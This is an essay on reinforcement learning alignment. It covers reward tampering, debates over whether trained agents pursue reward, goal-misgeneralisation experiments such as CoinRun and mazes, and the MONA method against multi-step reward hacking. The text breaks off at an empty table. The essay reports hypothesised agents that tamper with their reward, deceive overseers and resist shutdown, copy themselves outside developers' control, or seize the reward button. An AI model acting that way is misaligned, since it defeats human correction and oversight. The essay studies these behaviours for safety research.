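A reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to maximise expected return, so the better it works, the closer the agent's behaviour should come to what brings the most reward. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter point out that a very capable agent may find a way to short-circuit its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. If a person supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce that person.

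Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied this incentive formally in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking. A tampering agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. The boat that drove in circles exploited its reward function without changing it.

In their main example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designer wants only diamonds there. One number sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. The agent can flip either number between −1 and 1 by standing on that number's floor tile. At the start the reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user corrects both numbers if the agent visits the user's tile. A standard agent that acts optimally sets both numbers to 1 and pushes every rock and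 diamond into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it receives a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

Beyond the example, Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent *may* have an incentive to tamper. They draw a causal diagram and look for paths from an action, through the reward function, to a later reward. An incentive requires such a path, but it can be absent even when a path exists, for instance if every state already gives the maximum reward.

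*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument. People who notice the tampering may stop it, so an agent that maximises reward over the whole future also has reason to deceive them and to avoid being switched off until it can tamper safely. This extension applies only to agents with a long horizon. An agent with γ = 0 might press a button in front of it, but it would never take a step to prepare for pressing it.

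All of this describes optimal behaviour. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that practical agents are rarely ideal reasoners, but they argue that the ideal is worth studying because any intelligent agent has an incentive to get closer to it. But better reasoning helps with any goal, and an agent that cared about diamonds would use it to get diamonds. The argument therefore works only if reward is already the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a model with an objective of its own.

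### Turner's argument that reward only shapes the policy

Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, disputes that assumption. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The definition is behavioural, so the agent need not represent reward explicitly. An agent that presses the button at the fork, and reliably does the same in similar cases, is a reward optimiser.

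His argument is easiest to follow with a *policy-gradient* algorithm, which adjusts the parameters of the policy directly. The simplest one, REINFORCE, makes this update after each action:

θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π(a|s)

θ stands for the policy's parameters, G for the return that followed the action, and b for a baseline, such as an estimate of the state's value. The last factor, ∇log π(a|s), gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more probable. The return only sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite one if G is below the baseline.

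Suppose the agent at the fork goes right with probability σ(h), where h is an adjustable number that starts at 0 and σ is the function from the last section. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a baseline of 5.55, going right once raises h by 0.5 × (8.1 − 5.55) × 0.5 = 0.64, which raises the probability of going right from 50% to 65%. Going left has the same effect, because its return is 2.55 below the baseline. After many updates the agent nearly always goes right. The trained policy contains no record of the 8.1, or even of there being a reward. If the designer then deletes the reward function, the agent will keep going right.

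This policy has a single parameter, so it is too simple to have goals, but Turner argues that large networks need not pursue reward either. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it does so. The updates strengthen whatever went on in the network before the reward, which was probably about rubbish and bins. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because its training never strengthened thoughts about reward. It may even have a reason not to, since the resulting update would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear rubbish, which is what it now pursues.

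The convergence theorems don't refute this, because they assume the agent tries everything. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, which value iteration would eventually lead the agent to get. A real agent never discovers most such rewards through experience, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner makes several exceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise its reward across all computable environments, would seize its reward. If an agent already bases decisions on the thought of reward, reward will strengthen that thought too. He believes that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to acquire reward as a weaker, secondary motive. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy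 optimisation, a widely used successor). Model-free algorithms neither learn a model of the environment nor plan with one.

The update rule supports part of this argument, because it shows that an algorithm can use reward throughout training without producing a policy that responds to reward. It doesn't show that this usually happens. The robot leaves the button alone because Turner assumes that its earlier computations were about rubbish, which the update doesn't establish. He admits that he is unsure whether English descriptions of thoughts fit what happens in a network. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that he would soften the claim that the agent "won't" try to maximise reward to "won't necessarily".

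### What selection favours

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about food, friends and children. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as much as getting reward.

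Paul Christiano, who helped popularise learning rewards from people's choices, replied in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once an agent understands the world well, choosing actions because they will probably lead to reward works better than trying to complete the task, so over time training will favour pursuing reward. The two approaches work equally well only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

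Suppose a human grader predictably misjudges 2 answers in every 100. An agent that aims for correct answers earns 98 points, while one that gives the answers it predicts the grader will mark correct earns 100. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes the same problem for a chatbot trained on human feedback. The chatbot's critic might learn to give high values to honest replies, but a critic that favours replies matching the user's beliefs would predict the reward better and be about as simple to learn.

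Byrnes answered that training does not always produce the policy that earns more reward. Regularisation can favour a policy that earns slightly less, and an agent that already cares about the task and understands how training works may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

In another exchange in the comments, about exploration, Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about this number, and considers trying to increase it. Dai argued that even if the agent decides against it, training should favour a slightly altered version that decides to try. Quintin Pope replied that the algorithm can't look ahead like this, because if the agent never acts on the idea, there is nothing to reinforce. The REINFORCE formula supports Pope's point, since each update uses the return of an action that the agent took. But in a network, all actions share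 parameters, so an update for one action can also make more likely another that the agent has never tried.

Selection also happens outside the training run. Developers try many algorithms, network designs and settings, compare how much reward the resulting agents earn, and keep the best. An algorithm whose agents pursued something that only happened to accompany reward would do badly whenever the tests included environments where the two separate. So even if REINFORCE seldom produces reward optimisers, developers may keep searching until they find a method that does. But their tests have the same limitation as the training reward, since they cannot distinguish the pursuit of reward from the pursuit of something that accompanies it in every test. And if developers caught an agent pressing the button, they would presumably discard it.

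I find no decisive winner here in the algebra alone.

### Byrnes's argument about planning agents

Turner's restriction excludes agents that plan, which Byrnes expects powerful AI to resemble. In these designs, an actor proposes plans, an environment model predicts their outcomes, and a critic estimates how good those outcomes would be. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that such an agent generally judges a complex plan by its learned value function rather than the reward function, because the reward arrives only after the agent has acted.

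A critic that was accurate throughout training can still fail in a new situation, and an agent that invents new plans keeps creating new situations. Suppose the critic gives an untried plan a value of 8, and carrying it out brings a reward of −100. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls to −46 and the agent avoids that plan from then on. This works well as long as there is a next time, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to copy the agent to a computer outside its developers' control or to edit the reward function.

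Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would trigger a large reward in the brain, but they act on their learned values instead. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

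The example is inconclusive because someone who avoids the drug may have correctly predicted that addiction would bring withdrawal, illness and lost friends, and so less reward in the long run. To rule this out, we would need to know how the brain computes reward and how much of it a lifetime of drug use would bring. The example does show that people can reject a large reward they have never tried, based on an estimate.

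It makes sense for a person to avoid a drug, but an artificial agent that avoids reward in the same way is protecting its present goals from the reward that its designer meant to use to correct them. Pope adds, in a footnote to Turner's essay, that an AI might take control of the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change its values. An agent may therefore seize its reward mechanism without caring about reward.

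In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes problems with both long and short training. If training continues for long enough, the learned values fit the reward function too closely, including its errors, and the agent may force people to give it good feedback. If the designer stops training early, the values depend on what the agent happened to learn first, and it is unclear how they will extend to new situations. *What Values May an AI Learn?* adds that a critic trained to predict reward may end up giving high value to reward itself, or to something very close to it, so an agent that pursues learned value can also be pursuing reward. The paper suggests keeping information about reward and training away from the AI, or teaching it good values early and then freezing the critic.

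### Dopamine and salt

One finding about dopamine neurons in the midbrain of animals bears on how far a brain relies on stored values. According to *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, these neurons respond when an animal unexpectedly gets a sip of juice or a piece of apple. If a light or tone repeatedly comes before the juice, their response gradually shifts from the juice to the signal.

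Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) proposed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the neurons signal errors in the prediction of reward. Temporal-difference learning produces the same pattern. In the earlier fork example, the error when the reward of 10 arrives shrinks from 10 in the first episode to 1.25 in the fourth. An unexpected tone also causes an error, because the animal's prediction jumps when it hears the tone. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the response to such a cue grows with both the probability and the size of the reward, and appears to follow their product, the expected value.

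This fits the idea that brains learn something like a critic. But it describes the signal that drives learning, and leaves open whether the animal is pursuing the juice, the dopamine or something else. Animals can also infer values they haven't learned from direct experience. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, researchers taught 14 rats that cue A came before cue B and cue C before cue D, all without reward. They then paired B, but not D, with a reward. When the cues were presented again, the rats went to the food cup more often for A than for C, although no reward had ever followed A. The rats' dopamine neurons reflected such inferred values as well as stored ones.

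The second finding comes from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed rats a metal lever and then gave them a taste of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to dislike the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium, which had never happened to them before, and showed them the lever again. The rats immediately jumped at it and gnawed on it, even though the salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them.

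A stored value can't explain this. If a rat had learned a value of −5 for the lever, temporal-difference learning could have raised it only after the rat tasted salt in its new condition. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* stresses that the rats in an experiment of this kind did not taste salt in that condition before the crucial test. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains the change by letting the body's current state alter the effect of what the animal has learned. The rat knows that the lever goes with salt, and its need for sodium determines whether that is attractive.

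Adams's heavily trained rats, by contrast, kept pressing for pellets that they had come to dislike. Adams tested a practised action, while the salt experiment tested attraction to a cue, and the brain may handle these differently. Both kinds of control seem to exist in the same species. A rat that has never been short of sodium can't have learned how good salt would be when it is, so the link between need and value is presumably innate. A trained agent usually lacks such a link, and would respond as the salt-deprived rats did only if its designers built the link in or training had varied the need.

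There may be a third possibility besides pursuing reward and pursuing stored values. In standard theory, reward both updates value estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx proposes that in animals reward signals only update the estimates. They are evidence about how good things are, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. An agent like this wouldn't press the button, because it would recognise the 100 as misleading evidence.

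The agent's value estimates can still be wrong. De Font-Reaulx shows that when values are stored in a table, temporal-difference learning converges to the correct values if the signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically wrong, as sweetness can be as a sign of healthy food. He describes a possible kind of mind but doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

### What each design consults when it chooses

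The disagreement narrows if we ask what information an agent uses when it acts. In the next table, we apply this question to the button at the fork.

| Design | What it consults | What it does about the button |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Learned action probabilities | Whatever carries over from similar situations |
| Critic, as in Q-learning | Learned action values | With a table starting at 0, goes right until a random press, then presses |
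| Planner with learned value | Predicted outcomes, scored by a critic | Depends on how the critic scores an outcome it has never seen |
| Planner with reward model | Predicted outcomes, scored by predicted reward | Presses if it predicts the number in memory, goes right if it scores the outcome by the designer's rule |

Turner's argument fits the first design best. The policy does not look up any reward, so a new source of reward has no effect until the agent tries it. The second design behaves similarly at first. If the agent chooses at random among three actions one time in ten, its first press of the button takes about 30 visits on average. With a learning rate of 0.5, that single press raises the estimate for the button from 0 to 50, well above 8.1, and the agent presses it at every later opportunity. For such cases, Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent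 can understand what pressing it would do.

Byrnes's argument concerns the third design. Even if the environment model perfectly predicts the button's effects, including the reward of 100, the agent may still go right because its critic gives that outcome a low value. If the critic has learned to value anything that resembles a high reward, however, the agent presses the button on its first visit.

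The fourth design, which seems the most likely to seize its reward, has two versions. One predicts the number the agent will receive, which is 100 if it presses the button. The other predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function. Pressing the button doesn't take the agent past S2, so the designer's rule gives this no reward. Everitt and colleagues call the second version *current-RF optimisation* and credit the idea to Schmidhuber.

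Even this version can cause unintended behavior when the current reward function is wrong. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, an agent avoids the user and collects rocks if it considers how a corrected reward function would change its later actions. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of Sarsa may behave like the first agent and Q-learning like the second.

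Critics of Turner's essay cite planners as evidence that an agent *can* optimise reward. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If it searched every line to the end of the game, it would rely only on wins and losses, and errors in the network's estimates would not matter. Real searches stop much earlier, so AlphaZero combines the third design with the fourth. It pursues the result of the game only as the rules define it on a simulated board, so a button that altered the recorded score would not appear in its search.

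The same critics argue that the claim is still wrong when restricted to model-free algorithms, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself learns from reward. If REINFORCE trains a simple network without memory to choose between two levers, one of which gives reward more often, the network learns to pick the better one and keeps making the same choice when the levers swap places after training.

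Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained through many swaps. The better lever pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, so a failure on the lever that had been better is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. Four failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁴, or 256, so an ideal learner that began at 99 to 1 against a swap will now think one more likely than not. A network trained this way can come close to this behaviour, changing levers after a few failures even though its parameters no longer change. REINFORCE has trained a policy that contains its own learning procedure, and that procedure follows reward.

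This is a good objection to any rule that infers an agent's goal from the type of algorithm that trained it. But it doesn't show that the second network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because his definition requires a choice between reward and completing the task, and the lever task offers nothing to achieve apart from reward. Researchers can observe which goal an agent pursues only in situations that separate things that occurred together in training, as when they move the coin in the video game CoinRun.

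## Experiments that move the goal after training

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin by running and jumping past monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the monsters and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

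This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or runs into a monster also fails, but because it no longer acts capably. The reward function is correct in both cases, because it gives 10 for reaching the coin, wherever the coin is, and nothing otherwise.

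To make "appears to optimise" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for one of a list of possible goals, or it is following a fixed rule linking what it sees to what it does. If the goal explanation makes the path more probable, the policy counts as goal-directed. On a 20 × 20 grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and only 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths by hand. The calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun, so they inferred the agents' goals in that game by watching them play.

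All the game agents learned with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a discount factor of 0.999. Having so many levels prevented the agents from memorising routes, but in every level, running to the right brought the same reward as getting the coin. The agents had no memory, and the researchers did not update them during the tests, so an agent that found no coin at the wall could not learn from this.

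### What the critic valued and what the actor did

PPO trains an actor and a critic, which in these agents shared most of one network. Langosco and colleagues examined the two separately. They collected images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the critic's average output across them (n = 950). The output was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

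Part of this may be accurate, because the agent often runs past a coin in the middle of a level, so such a coin is worth less than 10 under its own policy. The error is clearest at the end wall, which the critic still valued highly even though reaching it brings no reward if the coin is gone.

The researchers also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's output, and found that the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. They caution that these results are hard to interpret and that the coin may still have had some influence.

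So far, the actor could have been following the critic, since it moved toward the end wall, where the critic's output was highest. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that went wherever its critic's output was highest would stop at the wall, or return to it after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked just before the wall, and the actor continued into positions with lower values.

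Three goals that led to the same place in training had come apart:

| Goal | Where it appears | Training levels | Coin moved | End wall permeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | The designers' reward | Ends at the wall | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | The critic's highest values | Ends at the wall | Ends at the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | The actor's behaviour | Ends at the wall | Ends at the wall | Passes through the wall |

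Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

This can happen because PPO's critic shapes the actor only during training. Moving right nearly always brought the agent closer to the wall, where the critic's values were highest, so the updates made the actor more likely to move right. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so no update trained the actor to stop there.

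The actor and the critic also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to know whether the part in front of it is defective, but the critic has to predict all the reward still to come, which also depends on how many parts are left. The paper also compares separate actor and critic networks with a shared one, in PPO agents trained on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun. The separate critic network held 35% more information than the shared network about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor network held 20% less. In Langosco's agents, the actor and the critic could disagree even though they shared most of a network.

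This kind of actor-critic agent, then, does not pursue its value function. It seemed to in training only because the actor and the critic led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

The result does not extend to agents that use learned values to choose actions. A Q-learning agent whose action values had the same error would have stopped at the wall, and the planning agents in Byrnes's argument might have too, but both would still have missed the coin.

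### Does the agent see the coin?

An agent that ignores the coin will touch it fairly often anyway, because it has to cross the level. Researchers disagree about how to allow for this. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even their agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this estimate implies, so they might have been weakly attracted to it.

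In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be luck, but the program has no rule for dodging monsters, so the trained agent may just survive longer and pass more coins. The paper also shows the trained agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. According to a footnote, one of Langosco's co-authors confirmed that the two papers used different baselines and considered the new scoring reasonable.

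(Some of the team work for a company, Aligned AI, and the paper promotes its proprietary method. That method raised the score to 71.70% after it had explored 50 of the new levels without reward and a person had picked the right one of two candidate goals. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the baseline figures don't depend on it.)

A fairer comparison keeps the agent the same and changes only the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated CoinRun with a different algorithm and many more levels, then made the coin invisible to the trained agent. The agent earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible. This is good evidence that their agent got coins by accident, though it can't explain why Langosco's agents did slightly better than their baseline.

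The agent may not notice the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure what to do. The agent mostly asked for help at the end wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely asked when it came across the coin in an unusual place.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two separate programs, directly on the changed levels, to decide when the expert should take over. The first, which received the game's images, called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to rely on ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent's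 internal state probably does not represent the coin at all. But they took that representation from one late layer of the network, so earlier layers could still contain information about the coin.

If they are right, it is misleading to say that the agent prefers the wall to the coin, because the agent does not represent the coin. This affects whether the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation, a term Shah and colleagues use only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Their provisional test of capability is whether a little further tuning would enable the agent to achieve that goal, but nobody has settled how much tuning the test allows.

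Missing information does not explain every case. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order, and this always worked. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake, but it kept following the partner as the penalties mounted.

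### Keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening a chest gives reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

With 5 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest, but with 10 keys and 5 chests, any key after the fifth is useless. The trained agent nevertheless went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The detour reduced its return, since at a discount factor of 0.999 a chest opened 100 steps later is worth about 10% less. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

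Here the agent learned to pursue keys, which were useful only for opening chests. The conflation theorems describe a similar result when the designers' reward already contains value, but in this game the reward was correct and the pursuit of keys for their own sake arose during learning. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because they offer a more frequent signal than chests. They examined the critic only in CoinRun, so it isn't known whether the critic in this game overvalued surplus keys or the actor had acquired a habit of walking to them.

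An agent in an experiment by Shah and colleagues behaved in much the same way with shields. It received a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. In its 25-step training episodes, a monster was nearly always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields instead of apples, although it had never received a reward for collecting a shield. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

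### Corners, colours and shapes

Langosco and colleagues also used two mazes. In one, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese after training, the agent still went to the corner. In the other, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line lay on the way). The training reward didn't favour shape over colour, so this counts as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines.

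"It wants to reach the corner" seems too simple a description of one of the cheese agents. In its training levels, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, were enough to predict the outcome 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps to get there.

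The cheese was clearly represented inside the network, unlike the coin. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, out of 128 at one layer, whose activity tracked the cheese's position. They replaced that activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing a single number at that layer often sent the agent towards a spot the researchers had chosen. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also track it in other ways. A likely reason for the difference from CoinRun is that the cheese moved around a little during training, which made its exact position useful.

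In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied choices between objects on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes it had never seen. Training had involved only one object at a time, so the agents had no reason to choose consistently.

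Yet they mostly did. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted the agent's choices from the difference between two scores, using the same σ formula as the standard model of people's choices between clips. If object A scores one point more than object B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the gem. Langosco and colleagues tested only one pair of objects, so their 89% may be due more to that pair than to a general preference for colour.

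The order of training also affected the agents' choices. Agents still pursued features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, as with a red cross followed by a black cross, the agents valued crosses more and black less than when the targets had nothing in common. These effects were real but fairly small, since a model that ignored the order of training predicted the choices almost as well as one that included it. Each agent also came from a single training run, although the many combinations of targets partly make up for that.

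### How much variety is enough

The obvious remedy is to move the goal during training too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agents went for it far more often, and higher percentages helped further. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

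It is a little surprising that 2% was enough. Suppose an agent that always runs right still hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time, about as often as Armstrong's simple program did. It would then lose 45% of the reward in 2% of the levels, or 0.9% of the total. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible return could leave that behavior unchanged.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. Suppose training may end with any policy whose return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour in at most a fraction ε of training levels, training may end with a policy that always pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in their experiments. In a maze with cheese in the corner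 and in a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough, so the 2% from CoinRun does not apply to every environment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its *regret* is greatest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. An agent that always runs to the corner has little regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so the method repeats the rare levels that expose the mistake. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels.

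All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when only 1% of levels were separating levels, and the strongest worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was. However, that version calculated the best possible return by solving each maze exactly. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, because the agent seldom did well enough by chance to show how much higher its return could be. The method also needs separating levels, or a way to create them, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Designers who don't suspect that the coin's position matters may never include a level where it differs.

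### Critics in newer systems

The CoinRun and maze agents are small by present standards. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, and each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Shah and colleagues say that many of the known examples were built to show the effect, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

In some larger systems, critics still cause problems in unfamiliar situations. *WCM* (2026) studies robot-control models that act on images and verbal instructions. With one standard method, performance in new situations dropped late in training. The researchers then set the critic's output to 0 everywhere, so that the actor learned from rewards alone. When the two versions were compared at equal performance in familiar situations, the one without a working critic did better in new ones. The researchers take this as a sign that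 the critic may have been overfitting. If so, a critic can harm an actor's behaviour even though the actor never consults it after training.

The kind of critic also matters. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two critics for language models that solve mathematical problems: a standard critic, which outputs a number directly, and a *generative* critic, which produces text to reach its estimate. The generative critic was modestly more accurate on problems like those in training. On harder competition problems, its mean squared error was less than half that of the standard critic. A more accurate critic improves the training signal, but the actor may still learn something else from that signal, as with the permeable wall.

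## Experiments that shorten the training horizon

Adding training levels that separate the coin from the wall helps only if the reward in those levels is correct. In many tasks nobody can be sure of that, because an agent may earn reward in a way that its overseers do not recognise as bad. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a different remedy. It trained each action only on its immediate reward, so the agent gained nothing from an action that led to reward later. To keep the agent useful, an overseer gave extra reward to actions that looked helpful for the future. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

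### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary.

Suppose the button at the fork, which writes 100 into the reward memory, has a cover. Opening the cover gives a reward of 0, and pressing the button on the next step gives 100. With γ = 0.9, opening the cover is worth 90, while going right is worth 8.1. Once an agent has tried both steps, ordinary training makes it more likely to open the cover. With γ = 0, opening the cover is worth 0.

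Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can take the agent into situations that people don't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder, but it was brilliant. The rules of Go determine who has won, but if a reward might be faulty, an overseer who sees an equally baffling strategy can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits the fault.

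### The two objectives

In state s, the two methods train the agent to choose the action a that maximises different sums:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + γ × (expected return from the next state)
- MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In ordinary training, information about the future comes from what happened after the action, while in MONA it comes from the overseer's judgement, which must not depend on observing those results. With a small change, the training program cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and then makes the usual policy-gradient update.

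At the fork, an overseer who knows about the 10 can assign an approval of 8.1 to going right, so the agent prefers that to the immediate 3. An overseer who sees no use in opening the cover gives that action 0. She doesn't need to know about the button or suspect the agent of cheating. But if somebody leaves the cover open, pressing the button earns 100 immediately, and MONA does nothing to discourage the agent from pressing it.

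A theorem in the paper makes this precise with a causal diagram like those of Everitt and colleagues. In such a diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the action to a reward that counts. In ordinary training, these paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the state they depend on, but no later state or reward.

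Under the theorem's conditions, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem also assumes that later states do not affect the approval. It concerns what the objective rewards, which may differ from what a trained network pursues.

### Why an estimate of value can serve as reward

MONA uses approval, which is an estimate of value, as reward. With a long horizon, using a value estimate as reward is the mistake that made agents stay in the intermediate state instead of moving on to the goal. MONA avoids this because each decision counts the approval only once.

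If the approval equals the discounted value of the next state under an optimal policy, then reward plus approval is the optimal action value, so even an agent trained with γ = 0 learns the best long-run action. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect overseer, whose approval reflects the values of some expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert in every state, provided that training finds the best action. So MONA can do better than perfect imitation of the expert, at least by the measured reward.

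Suppose the agent can wait in state S1 indefinitely, for a reward of 0 per step. In the next table, approval is the discounted value of the next state, with values of 9 for S1 and 10 for S2.

| Choice in S1 | Reward plus approval for this step | The same quantity summed over all steps, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
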